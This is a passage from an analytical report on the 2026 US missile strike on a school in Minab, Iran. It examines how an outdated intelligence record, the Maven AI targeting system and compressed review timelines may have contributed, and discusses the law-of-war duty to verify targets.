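Bloomberg's investigation in September contradicts that second part. According to EconoTimes, it cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who said that Maven used the outdated record and recommended attacking the school's site on the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted these recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Chennamkulath, summarising the same investigation, describes a chain of outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy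 reliance on AI. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

This account holds only if the recommendation changed what people did, either by moving the site up the list or by persuading someone to skip a check. The skipped check must also have been one that could find the error. A reviewer who spent three hours rereading the same database entry would have approved the strike just as a hurried one did, because the entry didn't include the analyst's 2019 note. Extra time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to get a new picture, search the internet or ask somebody outside the command.

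Maven's role in the strike also depends on what "recommended" means. If planners gave Maven an existing list to sort, the software affected when the site was hit and perhaps how closely people looked at it. If Maven built the list from the databases, it may have put forward a place that no planner would have picked. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* points towards the second possibility. It describes a preliminary Central Command assessment in which American maps failed to show the site's conversion to civilian use, and the site ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But it also calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

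David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said at a conference in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this requires only that somebody with authority approved the strike, which is also true in Bloomberg's account. It leaves open whether that person looked at the building, at a line on a screen or only at a total. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports a similar view of the whole war from former officials. They said that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

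The first day covered more than 1,000 targets, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many people review targets in parallel, and they can prepare fixed sites weeks in advance, so this average doesn't show how long anyone had to review the school. Nobody has published the more important facts, which are how many minutes someone spent on the school's entry and what information they had.

The software might also have affected when the school was hit. The authorities were sending children home when the missiles struck. A day later the school would probably have been empty, and the same mistake would have killed far fewer people. So if Maven's recommendation put Minab among the first day's targets, it could have raised the death toll even if planners would eventually have struck the site without it. This is speculation, because the order in which planners chose the targets is secret.

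None of these accounts involves a language model giving an out-of-date answer from its training data. Maven did include a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which Albergotti describes as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder reports that Claude also suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if it did, the error Bloomberg's sources describe was in the military's own records, so a model with current training data could have passed along the same label.

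I think the most likely explanation combines the two accounts. Without the out-of-date record, there would have been no reason to attack the school. The software then seems to have put that record into a strike plan faster than people were prepared to check it. Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the review, deserve more weight than the officials who spoke in March, within three weeks of the strike. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and officials have a motive to blame the software if they want to protect colleagues, or the analysts if they like the software. The unpublished report could change this assessment.

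### The comparison with Belgrade

Lindsay calls the parallels between the two strikes uncanny. In both cases, the databases were years out of date, and the target passed review even though somebody in the American government had the right information. Each time, a person who had noticed something wrong had no effective way to stop the strike. The officer in 1999 made phone calls for days, and the analyst in 2019 left a note where the people choosing targets would not see it.

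The outdated entry in Minab was itself the mistake, whereas the outdated embassy entry in Belgrade only removed a safeguard. Correcting the Minab entry would have taken away the reason for the attack, and Albergotti's military experts said that a target identified as a school would have come off the list.

The Minab error should also have been easier to find. Reviewers in 1999 would have had to work out that a plausible office building was not the intended one. In 2026 they had the correct location, and an ordinary internet search might have been enough to reveal the error. But the 1999 target was much easier to single out for a second look, because the embassy strike came from a single unusual CIA proposal, while the school was one of more than a thousand sites.

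A senior American diplomat publicly explained the error behind the Belgrade bombing step by step within six weeks, but nine months after the Minab strike, no American official has given a comparable public account of it.

### The UN mission's findings

The fullest public findings come from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. The Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain chairs it. In its report, published on 17 September, the mission covers two American strikes as well as abuses by the Iranian government, which it accuses of crimes against humanity in the repression of protesters.

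The mission interviewed 73 people inside and outside Iran and used satellite imagery, photographs and video. Its evidence had serious gaps because the war and an internet shutdown hindered its work, Iran ignored nearly three dozen requests for information, and the United States did not answer requests sent in June. Shalev counts three unanswered letters to Washington.

The mission concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", so the missiles had not gone astray and the damage had not spilled over from an attack on the base next door. This fits the account of a stale record very well, because such a record could explain why someone chose that building as a target.

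Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) quotes the mission's legal conclusion in full. The mission accused the United States of the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. It claimed only "reasonable grounds to believe" this, a lower standard than the proof a criminal court needs. In the same paragraph, the mission said it had reached its conclusion without American answers or full disclosure of the Pentagon's inquiry. The mission also called for full reparations to victims. Its report isn't binding, though courts could use its evidence later.

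"Indiscriminate" usually describes shelling a whole town or firing weapons that nobody can aim, so it is an odd word for these missiles, which were accurate and aimed at one building. It makes more sense if an attack counts as indiscriminate whenever the attackers have not done enough to establish that they are aiming at a military objective. That reading of the law is more demanding, and it raises the disputed question of whether honest reliance on bad data is a defence.

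Some lawyers with little sympathy for the war found the mission's reasoning weak. The article in Opinio Juris calls the American and Israeli attack on Iran an act of aggression and treats it as certain that both countries committed war crimes in it, but rejects the mission's war-crimes analysis as unconvincing. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case.

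The second American strike in the report hit Lamerd, another city in southern Iran, on the same day. According to the mission, Precision Strike Missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area, killing 22 civilians. The mission found this attack indiscriminate too. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report (Le Poidevin, 2026), also treats the two strikes together. The Lamerd strike is weaker evidence about old data, however, because Central Command denies carrying it out and no official has publicly traced it to an outdated record. The cause could have been an outdated record, a missile that missed, or a deliberate choice to hit something nearby with a weapon that spreads its damage widely.

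## What doctrine, law and audits say about checking target data

Whether the Minab strike broke the law depends partly on how thoroughly the attackers had to check the target before they fired. American officers must follow the law of war and their own military's manuals, and the manuals are far more specific. They require Arial for the labels on a target picture but let each command decide how old the evidence for a target may be.

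The two main manuals are the 2016 standards for developing targets, illustrated earlier with the invented compound, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's broader doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60*, from 2018. Later editions may have changed individual rules. NATO's equivalent, *Allied Joint Publication 3.9*, describes a similar six-phase cycle. American commanders serving under an alliance should follow any alliance doctrine the United States has ratified.

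### Who checks what

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards, the four intelligence agencies vet a target when a command asks them to. They review nine parts of the target's record, including its location, function and sources. Each agency then votes on whether its own intelligence confirms that the place performs the recorded function for the enemy. It can agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain.

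An agency with no relevant expertise or reporting has to abstain and explain why. If an agency doesn't answer, staff must tell the commander that the vote is missing and can't record it as an abstention. These are good rules, because without them a lack of evidence could pass for approval. But several votes in favour can still rest on less evidence than they seem to. The DIA manages the database and also votes on its entries, so it could approve a record based on the same reports its analysts used to write it.

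Operations staff and lawyers are responsible for validating targets. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the commander, or a general or admiral acting for the commander, decides. This happens once when a target enters a war plan and again when the command proposes to strike it. The second decision should take account of conditions that change quickly, such as who is nearby.

Lawyers usually have to rely on the record for a target's function. They know that forces may attack a barracks but not a working school, yet they need the record to determine which one the target is. As Just Security points out, a legal review that started from the DIA's old label would not have found the error at Minab.

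The 2016 standards also allow a commander to skip vetting, but advise against it because doing so "may significantly increase the commander's operational risk". Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff called vetting optional. They advised commanders to request it only for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or with both military and civilian uses, since requesting it for every target would overload the agencies. The agencies' answers don't limit a commander's authority to strike.

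Analysts are limited in number, so it makes sense to ration their time. But the commander has to know in advance which records are risky, and a stale record may show no sign of risk. Every field in the compound's record looks like that of an ordinary ammunition depot. The school in Minab was listed as part of a naval base, which is about as clear a military target as there is. A commander who followed this advice carefully might send a disputed office block to the agencies but not the school.

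Skipping vetting at Minab would therefore have been unwise but allowed under these rules, although the former official who spoke to the Los Angeles Times found it inconceivable.

### How long vetting takes

A vetting session should cover about 20 candidates, and agencies normally have ten working days to respond. A command can ask for answers within 48 hours, or sooner, if it explains why the need is urgent. It can't use this faster procedure just to speed up routine work.

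The first day of the war in Iran covered more than 1,000 targets, which would fill 50 sessions of the recommended size. The sessions would take 500 working days, or about two years, if held one after another at the normal pace. Even at 48 hours each, they would take 100 days. This suggests that a large opening attack has to rely mostly on vetting done long before the war. It isn't an estimate of how long the Iran list took, because agencies can run sessions in parallel and planners can submit fixed sites years ahead.

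In their 2016 standards, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that routine intelligence production may slow or stop in a crisis, just when commands are about to use the target records. They also accept that forces may attack targets that nobody has vetted or fully researched. In that case, the command should keep a list of sensitive places in the area and check it before each strike.

### Sources and dates

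Analysts have to cite their sources, giving each report's serial number, originator and date. Material that doesn't fit in MIDB, such as video from aircraft, goes into the target's electronic folder so that the vetting agencies can see it too.

Target pictures are better dated than the written statements beside them. A picture's heading must give the date of the image and, separately, the "intelligence cut-off date", the date of the latest intelligence used in it. The picture in the compound's folder would therefore show March 2014, even though the paragraph describing the depot is dated 2022.

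Each command's age limit uses the cut-off date. The rule requires information from within the limit to support the target's *function*. If staff applied this as written, a new picture of the compound's unchanged roof would not be enough to keep the compound on the list, although a program that compared only dates would accept the picture.

Under another useful rule, if the database lists a facility as inactive, the office responsible for the record must reassess the facility before a command puts it on a target list. An inactive site with a protected function, such as a hospital, can stay on the no-strike list in the meantime. If somebody had marked the compound inactive when the army left in 2017, this rule might have saved the clinic.

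Vetting also gives the agencies a chance to report nearby protected places that aren't obvious. If they report none, the record carries a standard sentence to that effect. That sentence reflects what the agencies knew on the day of the vote, and it will not change if a school opens next door a year later. *Joint Publication 3-60* calls for continuous updating of no-strike lists, but the school can be added only after someone learns about it.

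### No general limit on the age of evidence

Most of the intervals below come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards, and the last comes from their 2015 manual on estimating harm to civilians. Neither document sets a maximum age for the evidence that a place is still a military target. The published accounts of Minab don't include the limit Central Command had set for itself.

| What has to be current | Interval or age limit | Strength of the rule |
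|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a target's function | Each command decides | Required |
| Target lists in an existing war plan | Review at least every 3 years | "Should" |
| Backlog of nominated targets | Check at least every 365 days | Required |
| Aimpoints and outlines of facilities | Recheck every 5 years | Recommended |
| Pictures showing the surrounding area | Less than 12 months old | Preferred |
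| Imagery for estimating harm to neighbours | 90 days, or 180 with a waiver | Required |

The Joint Chiefs thus set a firm limit on the age of the image that staff use to measure the distance from a target to its neighbours, but not on the age of the evidence that the target is valid. It is reasonable not to set a single limit for that evidence, because an air base will probably still be an air base in five years, while a rented office may change hands in a month. Any one limit would be too strict for the first or too loose for the second. But the Joint Chiefs could have set different limits for different kinds of building.

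The five-year recheck of aimpoints should help, because reviewers have to look at current imagery and confirm the "status and function" of the building. However, they start by assuming that the basic information about the target is still valid. When a command asks another centre to prepare detailed target materials, it has to state that each facility "is still present/has been verified", but a depot that has become a clinic is still present.

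Using seven-year-old imagery at Minab may not have broken any of these rules. Central Command's limit could have been longer than seven years, or more recent information of another kind could have kept the record within it. Staff could also have ignored the limit, which is the only one of these possibilities that would clearly be a violation.

Commanders also have a reason to keep doubtful targets. The 2018 doctrine warns that removing one seemingly isolated target can make the whole list ineffective, so that planners need a different set. For example, if the aim is to cut off a city's fuel, destroying most of the depots may achieve little if one is spared. But a reviewer with a vague worry about a building may find it harder to speak up if removing it would disrupt the plan.

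### The legal duty to verify

The law of war is less detailed. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States never joined the treaty, but Just Security treats this duty as customary law, which binds all countries, including those that have not joined the treaty.

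Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building's past use therefore doesn't make it a lawful target. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, attackers must presume that it is civilian. This presumption is of limited use against stale data, because an officer who reads "naval base" in the record has no doubt that the site is military.

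The *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, completed in 2000 for the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), gives one of the fullest answers to how much checking is feasible. A committee wrote it to advise the prosecutor on whether to investigate NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. The report describes the duty to check targets as "high but not absolute". A commander has to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets, and forces must use their available technical means to identify targets. Commanders and aircrew keep some freedom to choose which resources to use.

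Neither the committee nor Article 57 sets a maximum age for intelligence. Just Security argues that target data must at least be "reasonably current". It says the Minab strike is hard to reconcile with the duty because the target was a fixed building, American forces could observe the area, and unclassified satellite images showed the change.

This is persuasive mainly because the check would have taken little effort. Tenet's complaint in 1999 that nobody could keep databases current for every city is a weak answer, because Article 57 concerns only the targets somebody proposes to attack.

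Lack of time seems a poor excuse for the Minab planners, even with more than 1,000 targets to recheck. If each recheck took half an hour, 1,000 of them would take 500 hours, or about a week's work for 13 analysts. Some buildings would take much longer, since nobody can settle the use of an unmarked warehouse in 30 minutes, but the school had murals and a playground to identify it. The planners also knew about the fixed sites long in advance, and the United States and Israel chose the day of their first strikes.

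### Does good faith excuse an attack on the wrong building?

Just Security describes the American position as holding that an attack is lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. Just Security instead judges an attack by what the target actually was. The school was civilian, so an attack directed at it violated the duty to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. A sincere but negligent belief doesn't make the attack lawful, though it may reduce the attackers' blame.

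The best argument for the American view is that people can act only on what they know. Two commanders might each hit a school, one without checking the building and the other because an elaborate enemy deception fooled him despite a week of checking with every available source. If legality depends only on what the building really was, both broke the same rule, and the commander who checked could have complied only by not fighting.

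Critics can answer that a country's responsibility is separate from any person's guilt, so a government can owe an apology and compensation for destroying a school even if every officer involved was careful. The United States paid China for the embassy although no court had convicted anyone. On this view, the family of a child killed in a strike can dispute that it was lawful even if the commander was careful and committed no crime.

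The American test also requires the belief to be reasonable, so the two sides differ less than they appear to. An officer who honestly trusted a bad record still has to show that trusting it was reasonable. Most of the disagreement about Minab is therefore about whether the planners could reasonably rely on the database.

The Yugoslavia committee considered this kind of reliance in the embassy case. It found that the embassy was clearly a civilian object, but advised the prosecutor not to investigate. The committee thought that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

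This makes sense as an account of how large organisations work. A bomber crew can't check a street address from the air, and a general who approves dozens of targets can't redo every analyst's work. If trusting a specialist were a crime, commanders couldn't approve targets without risking prosecution.

But the committee had also said that a commander must set up an effective intelligence system. A commander can't fully meet that duty by pointing to what the system produced. The committee blamed inadequate databases and the "mistaken assumption" that they would be accurate. It did not ask whether anyone at the agency that supplied the target had been reckless, or whether leaders had reason to distrust the databases. At least one leader, Tenet, had called for better databases in a secret paper two months before the bombing.

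The committee also argued that if precautions work in a very high percentage of attacks, a few failures don't necessarily show that the precautions are inadequate. This argument would help the military in both cases. Going by Hamre's count of the strikes that went wrong, NATO's overall record in 1999 looks fairly good by this standard.

A high success rate can be misleading, however, because most target records are probably correct before anyone checks them. Suppose 990 of 1,000 records are right. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be correct 99 percent of the time and will catch none of the ten errors. Judging whether the precautions work requires knowing how many of the wrong records they stop. After the embassy bombing, a Pentagon official said that cross-checks regularly led planners to drop targets. This is the right kind of evidence, but the official gave no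 numbers.

The committee's advice is also a fairly weak precedent. The committee was not a court, worked only from documents, and tended to assume that NATO's public statements were honest. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms.

### From an unlawful attack to a crime

An attack that breaks the law of war is not automatically a war crime. The ICTY committee thought the crime of unlawful attack required intention or recklessness, not just simple negligence. Roughly speaking, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and goes ahead anyway.

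The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, sets a higher standard. It makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. As Just Security reads the statute, the attacker must have acted with intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence is not enough. If everyone who approved the Minab strike believed that the building belonged to the base, their mistake falls well short of that standard. The United States hasn't joined the court, but most of its allies have.

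The difference between these standards could matter at Minab. If senior officers had heard warnings about old intelligence, as CNN's sources said, a prosecutor using the committee's standard could argue that the officers knew they might be bombing buildings that had changed hands and went ahead without checking. That argument would be much harder to make under the Rome Statute, because a general warning about old data isn't knowledge that a particular building is a school. According to Just Security, commanders are also unlikely to be liable for their subordinates' acts unless somebody specifically warned them about the misclassification.

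The UN mission did accuse the United States of a war crime at Minab, but on the lower standard of reasonable grounds to believe.

Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the next. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians, and this duty continues after the first weapon lands. If the teacher who put the gap at less than a minute was right, nobody had a realistic chance to look at the damage and stop the second missile. The important decision would then have been the earlier one to schedule the missiles so close together.

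A more likely charge, according to Just Security, is dereliction of duty under American military law. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out, wilfully or through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

The 2016 standards would help identify the people with such duties. One office is responsible for each facility's record, the command's targeting branch reviews the lists, and a named authority validates each target. But each could blame someone else. The office could say it never received a change request, the targeting branch could say the record was within its age limit, and the validating officer could say the intelligence was not his job. The charge also applies only to service members, and the DIA employs many civilians.

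American policy requires the military to report and investigate credible allegations of this kind. Just Security argues that the law also requires an independent investigation with public findings. The rules it cites establish a duty to investigate, but they don't clearly require the Pentagon to publish what it finds.

### Audits and everyday practice

The weaknesses of MIDB were known before Minab. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the project to replace it with MARS. It recommended that the DIA draw up a comprehensive plan for involving the people who would use the new system. Their involvement matters because they are also the people who notice mistakes. If the DIA builds a better database without linking it to the tools in which analysts record what they see, the analysts' corrections will still go missing.

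MARS was also late, and the DIA hoped to finish it around the time the war in Iran began. No public account shows that the changeover contributed to the Minab error. A new central database would not, on its own, solve the problem of unconnected databases that the Los Angeles Times described.

The rules on corrections have a similar gap. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standards, people who produce target folders must send a change request when they notice an error in MIDB. The analyst who flagged the Minab school in 2019 left a note in a separate tool. This probably broke the rule if the analyst was preparing a target folder, but it is less clear that the rule applied if the analyst was studying the area for another reason, even though the information was just as valuable.

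Officials may have followed other parts of the procedure as intended and still missed the error. A target list in a war plan should be reviewed at least every three years, and the Los Angeles Times reported that officials reviewed the Minab building several times. The reviewers seem to have confirmed that the record was in order without finding out what the building had become. If so, more frequent reviews of the same kind would not have caught the error.

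Specialists in protecting civilians might have asked a better question. In 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and provided for specialist staff at military commands. The Pentagon began dismantling this structure in 2025 under Pete Hegseth. Bloomberg linked these cuts to the specialists' absence at Minab.

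Civilian-harm specialists might not have found the school, since they could have started from the same database as everyone else. But they begin with the people who live and work nearby, while a targeting analyst typically starts with a building believed to be military and looks for reasons to confirm that. In Minab, someone who asked where the local children went to school could have found the answer in an Iranian business directory.

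## AI targeting systems in use and how they handle old data

When the missiles hit Minab, Central Command already had software, Maven Smart System, that could compare a target record with far more information than any reviewer could read. It combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, compares it to "Google Earth for war". White dots on the map mark places, and each dot is labelled with the place's coordinates, what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile.

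Nearly all public information about Maven comes from Palantir, which sells it, from officials who bought or use it, and from critics. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how American forces use the system in Iran, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss its performance there. The most detailed description, by CSIS, relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents, so it is a better guide to what the software can do than to how often it goes wrong. Nobody has published a count of the outdated records that Maven has caught or missed.

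### The map and the databases underneath

Before Maven, analysts worked across eight or nine systems and sometimes compared printouts from different terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven puts the data on a single map, which removes most of the work of gathering and comparing it.

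Palantir's software also puts information of very different ages side by side. A drone's video may be two seconds old while the record of the building below it is 12 years old. In documents quoted by CSIS, Palantir promises a "live, synchronized view of the Battlespace". This means that all users see the same map at the same moment, but the records on it may still be out of date.

Whether an officer notices that a dot on the screen is based on old data depends on what is displayed beside it. Manson doesn't mention an observation date, but she was speaking briefly on a news programme. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, says that platforms of this kind can flag how recent their data are and prompt further checks, and that planners can choose which datasets feed the recommendations. She concludes that the use of old data at Minab was preventable. She doesn't explain how the function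 works in Maven, or whether it is on by default. If users have to switch it on, those in a hurry may not see how old a record is.

According to a critic's analysis summarised in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, the descriptions come from the military's databases, which is how the school's old label reached Maven.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

The databases showed that many records were old. Cohen writes in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency".

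Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarizes an earlier CNN story, reports that the warnings were automatic and appeared in both MIDB and MARS. A target needed a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) also reports that the alerts appeared in the software staff use to develop targets. So at least one part of the system seems to have shown the age of the data to people with the authority to stop the process.

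It is less clear how specific the warnings were. Harici describes alerts about certain targets, while 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a report on the same CNN story for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a requirement to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Warnings on one record in twenty would help reviewers decide which records to check, but if nearly every record had one, reviewers would learn little from them and a commander who obeyed them would have almost no targets left on the list. How specific the warnings were also bears on the legal question of recklessness.

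Analysts did update part of the list. Pentagon leaders were pressing for more targets, and the analysts started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to American forces. They left many fixed sites for later. This order is sensible, since launchers move and can shoot back, and it resembles the priorities Tenet described in 1999. But if the base at Minab was too unimportant to recheck before the war, commanders could have waited to strike it until analysts had rechecked it, unless they had a reason for hitting it early that hasn't become public.

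Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to Bloomberg's sources as summarized in *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus. These staff may never have seen the database warnings, which would mean the warnings did not carry over from the database to the map. Or they may have seen the warnings and assumed that Maven had dealt with the problem.

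Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" (quoted in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter). The company also said there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike. If both accounts are right, some of Maven's users were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

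### What image detectors can see

Maven's detectors search satellite images and video for objects and draw a yellow box around each one. The military wants these detectors because it collects far more images than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

A detection is as recent as the image it comes from, so detectors suit targets that forces have to find and hit quickly. Manson describes a case in Ukraine where American analysts pointed out what they believed was a Russian mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later.

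Detectors are less useful for deciding whether an old record is still true, because they recognise objects rather than a building's function. Their categories can also be crude. Manson says that Microsoft, which supplied some of the early algorithms, at one point gave up on finer distinctions and labelled only people and vehicles.

Harici reports that CNN described a satellite image from December 2025 showing dozens of children playing in the schoolyard in Minab. A detector with those two categories might have labelled the children as people, the same label it could have given people at a barracks. Any image from that December was less than 90 days old on the day of the strike, recent enough to meet even the age limit for estimating harm to a target's neighbours. Someone would still have had to look at it and work out what the people were doing there. No public account establishes whether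 the reviewers had that image.

Detection accuracy is a separate problem from outdated data. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as poor weather. The detectors have probably improved since then, but even a better one would detect only what is visible.

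Software that compares old and new pictures of a site was better suited to revealing the change at Minab. But reviewers usually ask for a comparison only when something already looks odd, and Albergotti points out that without one they would have had little reason to doubt the record. Comparing pictures of every fixed target would solve this, though someone would have to look through all the harmless changes the software found.

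### What language models do

Defense One (2026) reports that Claude was one part of the larger Maven platform, correcting some early reports that described the American war effort as running on a "Claude-based system".

CSIS lists several tools that use a language model. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's information, and Maven Logic lets staff build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the military's imagery agency, told Manson that language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop possible courses of action.

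The age of the evidence can be lost at any of these steps. If an officer uploads a long intelligence report in which every item is dated and asks for a summary, the summary will include the dates only if the model repeats them. Palantir could require the model to do this, or could attach the observation date to each sentence automatically, but the public descriptions of Maven don't mention either.

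Ranking targets can also hide the age of the evidence. According to the Arms Control Association, commanders can ask Maven for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or communications sites and sort them by strategic importance. The association doesn't mention age as a sorting criterion, though it gives only a few examples. If targets are sorted only by importance, a headquarters that closed in 2016 can rank above a working depot that a drone filmed yesterday. A ranking that also factored in age would move the headquarters down the list, or at least send it to a reviewer first.

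After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Cohen explains that the first stages of a damage assessment establish whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. The report can therefore record a success if the intended building is destroyed, even if that building was a school. Software that uses only this kind of report could remove the target from the list, but would get no information about the error in the target's record.

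### Which model Maven uses and how old it may be

Claude was the first leading commercial model on the military's classified networks, where Maven runs. Palantir announced the deployment in November 2024. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires military vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

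SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear whose models, if any, would run inside Maven. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have named a replacement by early December 2026.

How often the military updates models on these networks is also unknown, but the available evidence suggests that updates are slow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on" and that he couldn't simply turn on a few other models. The six months allowed for removing Claude also suggest that changing models takes time. Both examples involve a change of supplier, however, and installing a newer version from the same supplier may be quicker.

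If a model's training data end in June 2025 and the military uses the model from March 2026 to March 2027, its knowledge will be 21 months old by the end of that period, even if its developer has released several newer versions. A public chatbot can partly make up for old training by searching the web, but a classified network is cut off from the internet, so a model there can search only the documents that someone has brought in. The delay matters most when the retrieved documents leave a gap and the model fills it from its training.

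### What the count of 1,000 targets means

The most quoted figure about Maven is more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, but sources differ on what it counts. CSIS says American forces struck that many targets with Maven's help, and that this was ten times what was possible before. Manson cautions that the number was not "exclusively down to AI". NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* says the software produced more than 1,000 strike options, and The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets.

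Reporters probably attached one official number to different steps of the process. If all of these figures were accurate, planners would have accepted nearly everything the software suggested, which would be alarming. The count of targets struck is the best supported, since the military announced it. The number of suggestions people rejected would be much more useful for judging the quality of review, but nobody has released it.

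Later counts come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried a Washington Post story, and from Al-Monitor and the Arms Control Association.

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Targets struck by the United States | CSIS |
| To 11 March | 5,500 | Targets struck by the United States | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| To about 11 March | 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets | Israeli attacks | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
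| After three weeks | 300 to 500 a day | Targets in the US campaign | Al-Monitor, citing CSIS |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | Targets struck by the United States | Arms Control Association, citing the White House |

After the first day, American forces struck an average of about 320 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's number. Planners could rely most heavily on peacetime target lists on the first day, so old records could also do the most damage then.

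Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks in the Iran war. Sankar is selling the product, and he didn't define the work. By his figures, a person who worked 12 hours a day for two weeks would have had about five minutes for each of 2,000 targets. That might be enough time to match a target with a weapon, but it's very little time to find out whether a building has changed hands.

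By the army's comparison, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Both cells handled time-critical targets, which forces have to hit before the opportunity passes, so the comparison doesn't measure how well 20 people could recheck thousands of fixed sites.

Maven's supporters can reply that automation frees people to do this kind of checking, and by Cukor's figures there was a lot of time to free. Whether that time goes into checking depends on what commanders ask for. Steven Feldstein, a former American official who spoke to O'Connor, said the systems mainly serve to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible.

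There is little evidence on whether Maven has protected civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced it. The number and type of strikes may also have changed, so this doesn't show that AI caused the rise, and early detectors are a poor guide to those of 2026. Still, the findings count against confident claims that the technology makes strikes safer.

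### Israel's systems in Gaza

The problem of old data takes a different form in Israel's best-known targeting tools, Lavender and Gospel. Lavender held information on thousands of Palestinians, while Gospel dealt with buildings and terrain, according to The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026). The newspaper says intelligence staff reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds verifying some targets before authorising a strike.

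Information about where a person is goes out of date much faster than a record of a building. An estimate of who is inside a house can be wrong within hours, and even in the minutes between an alert and a strike, a man can leave and his neighbours can come in. An officer with 20 seconds could read the time of the last location report if the screen displayed it, but would hardly have time to get a new one.

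Nilza Amaral of Chatham House told The National that Lavender made errors in 10 percent of cases. This figure doesn't separate errors caused by old information from other mistakes, such as wrongly identifying someone as a fighter, which can happen even when location data is current. The error rate is a reason to distrust a 20-second check, but it is only weak evidence about stale data.

The American and Israeli systems may also overlap. Five people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that both militaries were using Maven in the Iran war.

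### Changes to Maven after Minab

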